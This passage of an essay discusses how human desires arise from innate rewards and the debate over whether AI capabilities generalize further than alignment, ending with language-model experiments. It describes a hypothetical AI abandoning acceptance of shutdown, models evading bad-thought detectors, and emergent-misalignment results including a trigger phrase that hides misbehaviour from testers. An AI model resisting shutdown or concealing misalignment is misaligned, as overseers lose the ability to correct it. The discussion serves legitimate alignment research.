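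| Purchases so far | Value of holding the sweet | Value of holding the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 5 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 6.9 |

After the first purchase only the sweet has gained value, because she gave up the coin before anything good happened. On the second, the coin leads to a sweet that is already worth 5, so the coin gains value too. With more purchases both values approach 10, and then the sight of her grandmother's purse can start to gain value. The innate signal still responds only to sugar. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found dopamine-releasing cells in monkeys' brains that behave like the prediction error. At first these cells fired when a monkey got juice. After training they fired at the signal that came before the juice, and they paused if no juice came.

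Reasoning extends the value further than practice alone could. If someone tells the girl that a banknote is worth 20 coins, she can want the note before ever spending one. In Byrnes's terms, she imagines what it would buy, and her predictors respond to the imagined purchase.

The innate system also continues to affect the value of a learned signal. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported on rats that had learned to avoid a lever that appeared just before an unpleasantly salty squirt in the mouth. When drugs made the rats' bodies short of salt, they went straight to the lever and nibbled it, although salt had never tasted good to them. A stored value of "bad" could not have changed so quickly, so the rats must have kept a separate prediction that salt was coming, and their need for salt now made that prospect attractive.

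Byrnes gives a similar human example. Someone who feels sick finds it unpleasant to order a cake for next week, although she knows she will enjoy it by then. She may still order it by thinking of herself as a person who plans ahead, an idea that appeals to her even while cake does not. Her reasoning applies a motive she already had to the choice, rather than creating a new one.

A scientific prize is harder to explain than money, because people value the honour as well as what the money will buy. Byrnes assumes that there are innate social rewards too, for example when someone we admire takes a favourable interest in us. A path from there to a prize might go like this:

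1. A girl solves a riddle, and an older cousin whom she admires is impressed. An innate circuit produces a reward.
2. Her predictors connect this reward with solving things, and with the thought of herself as someone who does.
3. She reads about mathematicians, comes to admire them and imagines them being impressed by her work. That thought is rewarding too.
4. She learns that people like them award a prize. Winning it now predicts their admiration, so she finds plans that lead to it attractive.

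*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes another way to develop the same pride. A child may be proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses because the older children at school value it, or because she loves the films and that love has become part of how she sees herself. Many studious people may come to want to find and share the truth in the second way, in which case the wish to solve the problem comes before the wish for the prize.

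In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, a summary of his series on AI modelled on the brain, Byrnes traces all desires, including those for compassion and justice, to innate drives. This is convincing for sugar and money, but the explanation of the prize is incomplete because nobody has identified the circuit that responds to a cousin's admiration. Byrnes also says that science cannot yet explain why he sometimes wants to do a silly dance in front of a mirror. A theory that can link a desire to a few innate rewards through a chain of any length could explain almost any desire after the fact.

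### A common scale, taught norms and curiosity

A woman who sees a python coiled round her child has to weigh her fear of the snake against her love for the child. Tooby and colleagues argue that the brain must convert its many kinds of feeling into amounts on one scale, adjusted for how likely each outcome is. Brain scans give some support to this idea. In 2009 Vikram Chib and colleagues found that activity in one area low in the middle of the frontal lobes rose with the value people put on an item, whether it was a snack, a trinket or money. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher found a similar shared area in 2011, along with a region near the hypothalamus that tracked the value of food but not of money.

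With a common scale, the sources of value are still specific, but nearly anything can acquire a value. People may therefore be able to want about as wide a range of things as they can think about. The proposal that motives are narrow is true of the signals that train them, but much less true of what people end up pursuing.

People also learn norms without rewards like sugar or punishments like pain. In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy and his colleagues showed two- and three-year-olds how to play a new game and then had a puppet play it wrongly. Many of the three-year-olds protested, although nobody had rewarded them for following the rules and the rules served no purpose outside the game. Norms of fairness vary between societies. In one experiment, a player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, who can accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Henrich and his colleagues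 found in 2001 that the Machiguenga of Peru offered about a quarter on average, and the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia more than half.

Tooby and colleagues doubt that people could absorb values from others by general learning. Other people's interests differ from one's own, so a person who adopted their values would lose out, and watching someone make a choice does not reveal what she gave up to make it. Children also resist many of the foods and manners that adults press on them. These are good reasons to think children do not copy everything. But if children have an evolved motive to do things the way their group does, that motive can take on whatever content the group supplies.

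The same idea offers an answer to Wallace's question about the Santal prisoners who came back to hand over their wages. If breaking one's word has usually led to contempt, the thought of doing so becomes unpleasant and can remain unpleasant even when nobody would find out.

Curiosity is a broad motive, not tied to any particular object. In 1950 Harry Harlow and his colleagues reported that monkeys repeatedly took apart mechanical puzzles without a food reward. Byrnes thinks a general learner needs a drive like this, at least early on, because without one the learner would never explore enough to discover what is useful.

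People can also extend a motive by argument. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham reasoned that if the colour of a man's skin does not justify leaving him to a tormentor, the number of an animal's legs does not either. Hume's followers can say that this persuades only readers who already care about suffering, by showing them where else it occurs. That seems right, but such readers must also be uncomfortable about treating like cases differently, and that discomfort, much like reasoning, applies to any subject.

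### How the world corrects beliefs and motives

A hunter who digs for an armadillo in the wrong place learns of his mistake within the hour, and he gets similar feedback on his beliefs about weather or poison. He gets no such feedback on whether he divides his time well between hunting and courtship. Natural selection provides a standard for judging that division, but the results emerge only over generations. Tooby and colleagues write that "there is no truth of the matter for valuation". Some writers on AI rely on this difference in feedback when they argue that abilities generalize further than dispositions.

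In people the difference is sharpest for innate rewards, since someone born liking sugar will go on liking it even if it is bad for her. Learned wants depend on what they predict. The girl came to want her coin because she could spend it, so she will stop wanting it if the shops stop taking it.

Learned dislikes can be mistaken and still be hard to correct. In 1978 Ilene Bernstein reported that children who ate an unusual ice cream before chemotherapy that upset their stomachs were much less likely than other patients to choose it later. Adults, too, often come to dislike a food they ate before falling ill, even when they know that an infection caused the illness. Eating the food several times without getting sick would usually weaken the disgust, but they avoid the food because it disgusts them.

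Many false beliefs go uncorrected too. Students who have thrown balls all their lives still think the hand's force travels with the ball. A false belief about a distant star harms nobody. Tooby and colleagues add that people may hold beliefs because their friends do, or because it suits them to blame a rival. Experience corrects a belief only if someone acts on it and the result shows it was wrong. More beliefs than motives meet that condition, so the asymmetry is real but a matter of degree.

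Other people correct motives that the physical world does not. A child who grabs toys soon has nobody to play with, and a man who takes without giving loses his trading partners. This feedback works many generations faster than natural selection, but it may change what people do without changing what they want. In an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported in 2002, members of a group could keep their money or put it into a shared project. Contributions rose when players could pay to fine those who gave little, and fell again when the fines ended.

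Approval may have a more lasting effect than fines, since the girl who enjoyed her cousin's praise may go on solving riddles long after he has lost interest. But approval works only on people who care what others think, which is one reason psychopaths are hard to reform. It also steers people towards whatever their companions admire, so a boy in a gang of thieves can learn to take pride in stealing.

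## From human transfer to trained systems: the argument and where the comparison fails

Experience corrects mistaken beliefs more often than mistaken motives, and two writers have based a prediction about AI largely on that difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, expects an AI system's abilities to carry over into new situations while its alignment breaks down. Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued the same in an essay that year. Both rely on the history of our own species, and their argument has five premises:

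1. Natural selection tested our ancestors only on ancestral tasks, such as finding food and raising children, and by one criterion, how well they spread their genes.
2. Human abilities nevertheless reached as far as landing on the Moon. This did not require many generations in which the worst rocket engineers died out.
3. Humans could do this because successful thinking about any subject has a common core, which selection found while it was solving narrower problems.
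4. Human motives did not come to track the criterion. Once people understood reproduction well enough to pursue it deliberately, they invented condoms.
5. Developers train AI systems by a process that is alike in the relevant respects. *Gradient descent* repeatedly changes a network's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it does, in whichever direction reduces its errors in training.

They conclude that capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far. Soares calls this turn of events a "sharp left turn".

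Yudkowsky expects systems trained on different tasks to learn much the same way of finding things out, because training corrects wrong beliefs. Goals do not converge in this way, because many different goals produce the same good behaviour on any limited set of tests. Soares compares good reasoning to arithmetic. Everyone who counts apples correctly follows the same laws, but those laws do not determine what anyone wants to do with the apples.

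Soares also thinks that growing abilities would damage alignment. He imagines a company that trains an AI in video games to let certain characters remove it and not to strip the landscape for materials. The AI also learns to answer moral questions correctly. When its reasoning improves enough, it works out that, whatever its goal, it can achieve very little once it is shut down. Its habit of accepting shutdown then conflicts with most of what it has learned about getting things done, and Soares expects the AI to lose the habit.

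### Whether human thinking has a common core

If people reached the Moon by using many separate mental abilities, an AI might improve in one field without improving in others, so there would be less reason to expect a leap in all of them at once. The table compares the third premise with each account of the human mind.

| Account | What carried ability into new domains | Does the premise survive? |
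|---|---|---|
| Specialized modules | Old mechanisms that new problems happen to trigger, or new combinations of them | No, unless "module" is broad enough to include general reasoning |
| Cognitive niche | Cause-and-effect reasoning, which people extended to abstract subjects by metaphor | Largely, though people may do badly where no metaphor fits |
| Cumulative culture | Techniques and records that built up over generations | Only in a weak form, because much of the ability belongs to the population |
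| Neuronal recycling | Older circuits with a function close to the new skill | Not for reading, but perhaps for programming, where the older function seems to be following rules of any kind |
| Core knowledge | Early systems for objects, number and so on, which people combine through language or some other medium | In part, since the means of combining them is general and the systems are not |
| Multiple-demand network | A general ability to divide problems into steps | Yes, but people also need knowledge of the subject |

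Yudkowsky holds a strong version of the premise, that a fairly simple core explains why general intelligence exists at all, instead of a collection of unrelated special-purpose solutions. Defenders of massive modularity think humans have more or less such a collection. Evidence from the multiple-demand network at least partly favours Yudkowsky on this point.

Culture is a bigger problem for Soares, as the fate of Franklin's expedition suggests. He reports hearing the objection that humans may owe their power over other species simply to culture. He doesn't answer it in his essay, and says only that refusing to believe in a hard problem is a sure way to avoid tackling it.

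Yudkowsky describes the core as something that suits any orderly environment, so it need not be a particular part of the brain. A hunter looking for an armadillo and a chemist testing a compound both guess, check and discard, and a whole society can do the same. On this reading, the evidence about brain regions matters less, but the experiments on transfer still matter, because they suggest that people's general ability is mostly a capacity to learn. The engineers behind the Moon landings had studied for years and seen many failures, such as the first American attempt to launch a satellite, in December 1957, when the Vanguard rocket exploded on its launch pad.

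The Moon landings therefore show how far people can get by learning, but they are little evidence of what a mind shaped by foraging could do in a new field without learning it. The third premise is most defensible as a claim about learners, and it applies most clearly to an AI system that can keep learning in fields its training did not cover.

### What happened to human motives

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, disputes the fourth premise. He argues that human intelligence was an enormous success by natural selection's measure. If intelligence usually turned animals against reproduction, we would expect to find the ruins of cities that clever dinosaurs had built before they died out, and nobody has found any. But as far as we know, no other animal ever came close to building a city, so there were few chances for this kind of failure.

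Steve Byrnes, who divides the brain into learning and steering subsystems, reviews the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He points out that people who wanted above all to spread their genes would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. This is compatible with Cannell's view, because people can leave many descendants without valuing that for its own sake.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope, in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), explains that selection never gave people a wish for genetic fitness because ancestral humans had no concept of it. Selection gave them a liking for sugar and sex instead, and these likings have held up well in new surroundings, as the popularity of ice cream shows. The human case therefore illustrates how a training process can produce behaviour that looks right without ever instilling the intended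 goal. Soares's story about shutdown is closer to a different failure, which the human case does not illustrate, where a mind holds a goal and then loses it as its abilities grow.

### A small genome and a large network

Pope objects mainly to the fifth premise. He divides every learner into three levels. The top level is the instructions for learning, which are the genome in a person and the training code in an AI system. The middle level is what the learner has stored, in the connections between brain cells or in a network's weights. The bottom level is the learner's current activity. Evolution changes the instructions, whereas gradient descent changes the stored content directly.

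On this view, a forager and a rocket engineer are two learners that developed from nearly the same genetic instructions but had different experiences, so comparing them doesn't show how a single trained system behaves when its surroundings change. Pope compares evolution's influence over human values to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by changing only the shape of its fuselage at take-off, without knowing where the airport is.

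A network can also hold far more information than a genome. A human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which takes 2 bits to record because there are four possibilities. A large network might have a trillion weights of 16 bits each.

Genome: 3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes

Network: 10¹² × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or 2 terabytes

The network holds about 2,700 times as much information as the human genome, which weakens the comparison for both abilities and dispositions. The human brain has something like 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to specify individually, so people have to inherit ways of learning. A network has room for a great many separate solutions and might do well in training without finding a common core. Evolution could influence what people want only through crude signals such as sweetness, while gradient descent can change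 whatever in the network led to a bad action.

But more room does not give developers more control. A person's choice of the better of two answers provides at most 1 bit of information, so a million choices provide at most 125 kilobytes, one six-thousandth of the genome's capacity. Most of what a network learns about human values therefore has to come from its training text. Yudkowsky adds that training scores only a system's behavior, so a system that behaves well for an ulterior reason would get the same score as one with the intended goal.

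Yudkowsky foresaw the objection that gradient descent has less of a bottleneck than the genome. He answered that people who raise it neglect the only known case in which an outer process produced general intelligence. That is a fair reminder of how little evidence there is, but it doesn't explain why the bottleneck should make no difference.

### Learning, culture and supervision

People keep learning throughout their lives. They needed generations of further learning to get from foraging to rocketry, and a modern adult craves ice cream because she has eaten some and enjoyed it, so her new motive came from a new reward. Developers usually fix a language model's weights before release, and such a model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone stores it. Human history is therefore a poor guide to how far the model's abilities will spread or its dispositions will drift.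 This doesn't hold if developers let a model keep learning as it works. For that case, Pope advises against rewarding AI systems for bad actions, though he admits that this is hard because developers often don't know exactly what their reward signal favours.

A commenter on the essay *The evolution argument sucks* suggests a closer comparison, in which a person's innate reward circuits correspond to the training process and her learned values to its result. By this comparison, human alignment is a partial success. The girl who came to value coins still wants the sweets they buy, but Byrnes points out that people also take Ozempic to suppress an appetite they would rather not have. The commenter thinks experiments on language models would be better evidence than any analogy.

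Pope attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture. For most of the history of life, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. A brain that adjusts itself twice a second makes about 1.3 billion adjustments in 20 years, while natural selection acts roughly once a generation. When people began to pass on part of what they learned, each generation could build on the results of this much faster process. Pope argues that AI developers have no similar untapped source of improvement, because a language model learns from the written record from the start, so a sudden leap in abilities is less likely.

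The written record also weakens the claim about dispositions. It contains many explanations of what people value, so a model can learn the concepts its developers want it to care about, whereas foragers had no concept of genetic fitness. But understanding honesty doesn't make a person or a model honest, and the model also learns from this text how swindlers think.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objected that AI systems that do AI research, or find training data for their successors, would resemble people who teach their children, so abilities could still leap. He also rejected Pope's claim that evolution is no evidence at all. He argued that we would expect something different from AI if civilization had taken millions of years to develop and people had consciously tried to spread their genes, so what actually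 happened is some evidence about AI.

Pope answered him in terms of probability. Let G be the hypothesis that some general feature of learning processes produces sharp left turns. Human history multiplies the odds of G by

P(human history | G) / P(human history | not G)

If G is true, human history is what we would expect, so the top probability is about 1. Pope says that Soares's argument requires the bottom probability to be near 0, which would make the factor enormous. Pope puts it near 1, arguing that the invention of cultural transmission would have produced the same leap even if G were false, so the odds would barely change. If it is 0.5, the factor is 2, and someone who gave G a 20% chance should now give it 33%. Mowshowitz is probably right that the factor is more than 1, but his thought experiment doesn't show that it is large.

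Developers can also inspect what they have made and retrain it, whereas natural selection has no foresight. If a company finds that its model lies in certain situations, it can try to correct this before release. This weakens the claim about dispositions but not the claim about abilities, because developers generally want abilities to generalize. Soares accepts that people have a better chance than natural selection had. Early results on how well the effects of retraining generalize are mixed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that documents about a model's intended conduct could change which values it learned from the same later training, but OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes effects that weakened in situations less like the training material.

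Yudkowsky replies that developers cannot safely run the tests that matter most. They would need to see how an AI behaves when it could overpower them, and if it behaved badly, they would not get to retrain it. He also warns that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses.

The remaining difference is that human achievements come from a whole species, while a trained system is one network. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, and they relied on centuries of records. Human history therefore overstates what one AI system could do by itself, though developers can run thousands of copies that divide up the work as people do. Human history may also be too reassuring about the dispositions of AI systems. People vary, so a thief usually has honest neighbours who may stop him, but copies of one network share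 its flaws.

### Judging outcomes and caring about them

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, reverses the conclusion. He thinks it is easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about, so a system's grasp of values should reach further than its skills. He gives five reasons:

- Developers often train a *reward model*, which scores a system's answers, by adding a small component to a much larger network. This works well although they put little effort into it.
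- A system that is unsure whether something is good can assume it is bad and usually do fine. Uncertainty about how to achieve something is much harder to deal with.
- Checking is easier than finding. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions to find one that divides 8,051, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051.
- Most human problems come from not knowing what we want or being unable to get it, and few from mistaking bad situations for good ones.
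- Young children know what they want, even in unfamiliar situations, long before they can get it.

Most of these reasons concern recognizing good outcomes, which is itself a capability. A system could recognize good outcomes without being disposed to act on that knowledge, as psychopathic offenders seem to. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post on the same question, also argues that the main obstacle is not AI systems misunderstanding what their supervisors want. Soares had already said that correct answers to moral questions would not reassure him. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but he doesn't think an enhanced chimpanzee would be any more willing to give up its hunger drive for the sake of its genes.

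Millidge's example of the children is a closer comparison because it concerns what someone wants. But children have wants of their own, often against their parents' wishes, and the question for developers is whether they can choose what a system wants.

Judging outcomes also gets harder when the plan is unfamiliar. A judge may know that a cure for cancer would be good but not know enough chemistry to tell whether a particular molecule is a cure or a poison. Yudkowsky expects a powerful AI's most useful plans to be hard to judge in this way. Assuming the worst about everything unfamiliar would be safer, but it would also rule out the cure. Millidge accepts that a system may find bad answers that score well, especially if it is much more powerful than the model that scores it. He also says he does not fully understand how to instil values.

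His argument is strongest when stated conditionally. If developers can attach a system's motives to its knowledge of human values, those motives could guide it even on matters where nobody yet has the skill to act. People can firmly oppose releasing a new plague without knowing how to make one.

### Ideas that create new situations

Byrnes thinks the two sides are partly imagining different AI systems. He says the ingredients of open-ended progress are generating ideas, selecting the good ones and accumulating them so that new ideas can build on old ones. Evolution does this through mutation, survival and inheritance, and scientists do it through hypotheses, criticism and textbooks. Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new information.

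Selecting good ideas is often hard. AlphaZero's chess simulator could detect checkmate, and software can check a formal proof, but no program can reliably tell whether a business plan or a moral theory is sound. People judge such ideas imperfectly, by whether they make sense and fit with what they already know. Byrnes thinks Pope's account covers how people pass on ideas but neglects how they select and accumulate them. In 2025 he judged that released models could not yet do all three to any significant degree by themselves, though he joked that this might already be out of date.

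People who can do all three keep changing their own circumstances by inventing things like contraception, ice cream and video games, and so face choices no one faced before. They can still use experiments and consistency to help find out which ideas are true, but Byrnes sees no equivalent test of which new desires are good. This is his version of the case that capabilities generalize further.

Byrnes also dislikes the comparison with natural selection and replaces it with a story. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago. She gives them a powerful way of learning and a set of innate drives, and adjusts these until people in Africa reproduce well. When she returns in 2025, she finds people taking pills to avoid conceiving and satisfying their drive to explore with imaginary landscapes indoors. Ev stands for AI developers, who also write the learning instructions, so the story avoids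 much of Pope's objection. She is surprised even though she designed the humans herself, and Byrnes expects developers to be surprised too.

But developers can watch their creations, whereas Ev left hers alone for 100,000 years. People who think alignment generalizes further than capabilities usually imagine an AI that works closely with people and can ask them when it is unsure. People who think capabilities generalize further usually imagine an AI that goes through many rounds of new ideas by itself, with each round changing its options and its understanding of its goals.

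Byrnes considers three reasons for optimism and is sceptical of all of them. People might stay involved in every step, but he expects developers eventually to build systems that don't need them. An AI might use its inventiveness only on the problem it was given, which he thinks is unlikely by default but not hopeless. Developers might also attach an AI's goals directly to a concept it has learned, which Ev could not do. He thinks this might work, but there is no historical example of a goal installed this way lasting through repeated rounds of new ideas. One reader of his review was more hopeful, arguing that goals based on concepts carry over better than goals based on bodily signals such as taste.

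Another option, which Byrnes calls a cop-out, is for developers to try to give AI systems social and moral drives like ours, and then accept whatever those systems come to value. Most parents are similarly happy to leave the world to their grandchildren without knowing what they will want.

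## How far abilities and dispositions spread in language models

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that good reasoning about any subject has a common core. Researchers can look for such a core more easily in a language model than in a brain, because they can record every number inside the model, change any of them and run the same problem again. They can also train copies of one model in different ways and compare the results. These experiments are poor evidence about much more powerful systems, but they measure how far abilities and dispositions spread beyond training in today's models.

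### Separate neurons for separate kinds of reasoning

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) looked inside language models for the kind of specialization that neuroscientists have found in people. They gave six models 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about people. They compared the *neurons* the models used for each task. A neuron here is a unit that produces a single number, its activation, as the model processes text. Each model had between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons.

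The method had five steps:

1. The researchers wrote each problem in two versions that look alike but have different answers, such as 132 − 129 and 130 − 129, or "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost the competition".
2. They recorded every neuron's activation on both versions.
3. They gave each neuron a score, the difference between its two activations multiplied by its influence on the answer. A neuron with activations of 3 and 1 and an influence of 0.5 scores 1. A neuron with the same activations but no influence scores 0.
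4. They listed the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured how far the lists for different tasks overlapped.
5. They disabled the neurons on one task's list while the model worked on another task, by giving them the activations that belonged to the altered version of the problem.

The overlap between two tasks' lists is the number of neurons on both, divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each list has 2,000 neurons, those averages correspond to about 457 and 117 shared neurons. When the researchers grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups matched the four domains well, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

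Disabling neurons had a similar pattern of effects. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain whose neurons the researchers disabled | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All tasks | 25.9 | 2.5 |

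The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

To check whether the domains appeared only because tasks in the same domain use similar words, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019 that handled the language tasks but failed nearly all the others. Its neurons separated language from the rest but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning, so similar wording alone does not produce the pattern. However, GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a problem, which left little difference for the method to detect, so the comparison is not evidence that separate neurons make a model reason better. Grouping tasks by how similar their sentences were also partly recovered the domains, with an agreement of 0.39.

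The separation is also less complete than the averages suggest. When the researchers listed the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, though longer lists always overlap more. Even the 117 shared neurons are far more than chance would produce, since two random lists of 2,000 from 2 million would share about two. Disabling neurons by substituting activations from the altered problem also exaggerates how much the model depends on them, because those activations push it towards the wrong answer. In one model, this substitution cut accuracy on formal reasoning by 32.9 points, but setting the same neurons to zero cut it by only 6.2. Setting them to zero cut accuracy in other domains by 0.7 points, so the difference between domains remained.

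*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that one compact set of neurons does a model's arithmetic whether the problem is written in symbols, as a story or as code. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with tasks that use language to reason or recall facts. The two groups shared few components, but the tasks about form also shared few with each other, so the researchers found no single language network like the one in people. Still, the parts of a model that handled one task about form did better on other tasks about form than on reasoning.

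*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) tested a model with the comparisons that neuroscientists use to find brain networks in people. Some units strongly preferred language, others preferred hard arithmetic, and others weakly preferred stories about what people think. As Han and colleagues point out, the study did not test whether these sets of units overlapped or whether the model needed them.

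### A workspace for several kinds of reasoning

Specialized neurons could still exchange results through a general mechanism. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's model Claude has a small set of internal activity patterns, called the J-space, that do this. To find them, researchers calculated, for each word, the pattern that makes Claude more likely to produce that word later, averaged over a thousand texts.

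In one test, Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the pattern for it became active partway through Claude's processing. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while Claude answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to the correct ones for China, so different processes must have been using the same representation of the country.

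The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity and holds a few dozen concepts at a time. When researchers removed its contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. This is a little like the loss of fluid intelligence after frontal brain damage.

The evidence for a common medium comes from a company studying its own model, with a method that looks only for patterns connected to words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the method misses many concepts that take more than one unit of text to express. It also notes that Claude has no obvious counterpart to the separate processors that, in one theory of the human brain, compete for entry to the workspace. But the results are compatible with those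 of Han and colleagues, who studied neurons rather than the signals that pass between them. Cosmides and Tooby proposed that people have a similar arrangement, in which specialized mechanisms contribute to one mental workspace. A common core of reasoning could be a medium of this kind, in which case a model would still need the right specialized mechanisms to reason well about a new subject.

### Does practising mathematics help with anything else?

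Developers train many models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code, and training strengthens whatever produced correct answers. Chess lessons and memory training did little for people outside the skill they practised. The results for models are more encouraging but uneven.

Some of the unevenness depends on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning with models that had learned to imitate worked solutions. Only the first group improved outside mathematics. The advantage of reinforcement learning may be mostly that it causes less forgetting. According to *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), imitation made a model worse at some skills outside mathematics, while reinforcement learning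 preserved them but added little.

How far an ability spreads also depends on the subject. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers trained one small model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any of the four improved its mathematics. Its science improved less from training on other subjects, and its logic and puzzle-solving hardly improved unless it was trained on them directly. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on puzzles often improved mathematics but had inconsistent effects on code.

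*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a different result for mathematics. Training on mathematics helped with every other subject tested, but mathematics was the hardest subject to improve by training on something else. Training on SQL, a language for querying databases, transferred least. The study's figures are statistically guaranteed lower limits on accuracy, so a low figure does not necessarily mean a poor score. That may explain part of the disagreement.

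Before this training, the models had already processed a great deal of text about each of these subjects. A model that gets better at mathematics by solving logic puzzles may have learned to work in steps and finish with a clear answer, which would let it use mathematics from its earlier training. Studies of chess lessons that lacked an active control group had a similar weakness. A comparable control for language models would reward them only for setting out their work and giving an answer in the right format.

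Transfer also depends on which problem-solving strategy a model learns. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), researchers trained models on artificial equations about strings of letters to control exactly how the test problems differed from the training problems. Changing the strategies the models learned significantly improved their performance on unfamiliar problems.

### A general factor in test scores

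Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, just as people do. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed 19 models' scores on the same five tests, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, harder mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single factor explained 90% of the variation in scores, far more than one does in people. According to *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests.

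Finding a general factor doesn't establish what causes it, in models or in people. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Newer models likewise do better than older ones on almost everything, partly because they are larger and learned from more text. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an analysis of 29 models in which the main factor correlated at 0.70 with a measure of model size, so size seems to matter. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also finds a general factor, but tests with similar content, such as two that both include mathematics, remain correlated after accounting for it.

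Krakauer also grouped models by release date. On a set of four tests, one factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length. This drop would suggest that models are becoming more specialized, but the later group had only four models, and with four models the leading factor must explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random.

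OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that current algorithms generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. He adds that OpenAI could probably make its models better at mathematics but has given priority to automating AI research. A model's uneven strengths therefore depend partly on what its developers can measure and what they choose to work on, as well as on how far each skill spreads by itself.

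### Games without instructions

Testing on new kinds of task can help distinguish general ability from preparation. In March 2026, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of small games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games.

| Result from the ARC Prize Foundation | Score |
|---|---|
| Best model in March 2026 | 0.5% |
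| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, set-up with OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

The last two rows come from the same model on the same day. The difference is the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and manages the record of what has happened so far. The second harness used features OpenAI designed for handling long records. The Foundation uses the 62.7% figure for comparisons with other models.

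The higher score is the one to use for judging what a company could do with GPT-6 Astra, just as we would let an engineer use paper, while the lower score is better for comparing what different models learned. By either score, models went from failing almost all of the test in March to passing most of it by September. Some of that progress may come from developers studying the format once the test was out. The games are also small worlds with definite rules and easily scored results, so they test the kind of ability that Pachocki says improves fastest.

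### Bad code and bad conduct

Dispositions can spread a long way from very little training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and their colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives insecure code with no warning. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

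When the user in the training examples explained that the flawed code was for a security class, training on the same code produced almost no misaligned answers. Learning bad code was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, which seems to depend on what the code implied about whoever supplied it. The researchers also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was there, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

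Training on data other than code can also cause misalignment. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and their colleagues reported in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that training on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice could produce misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and that very small models were also affected.

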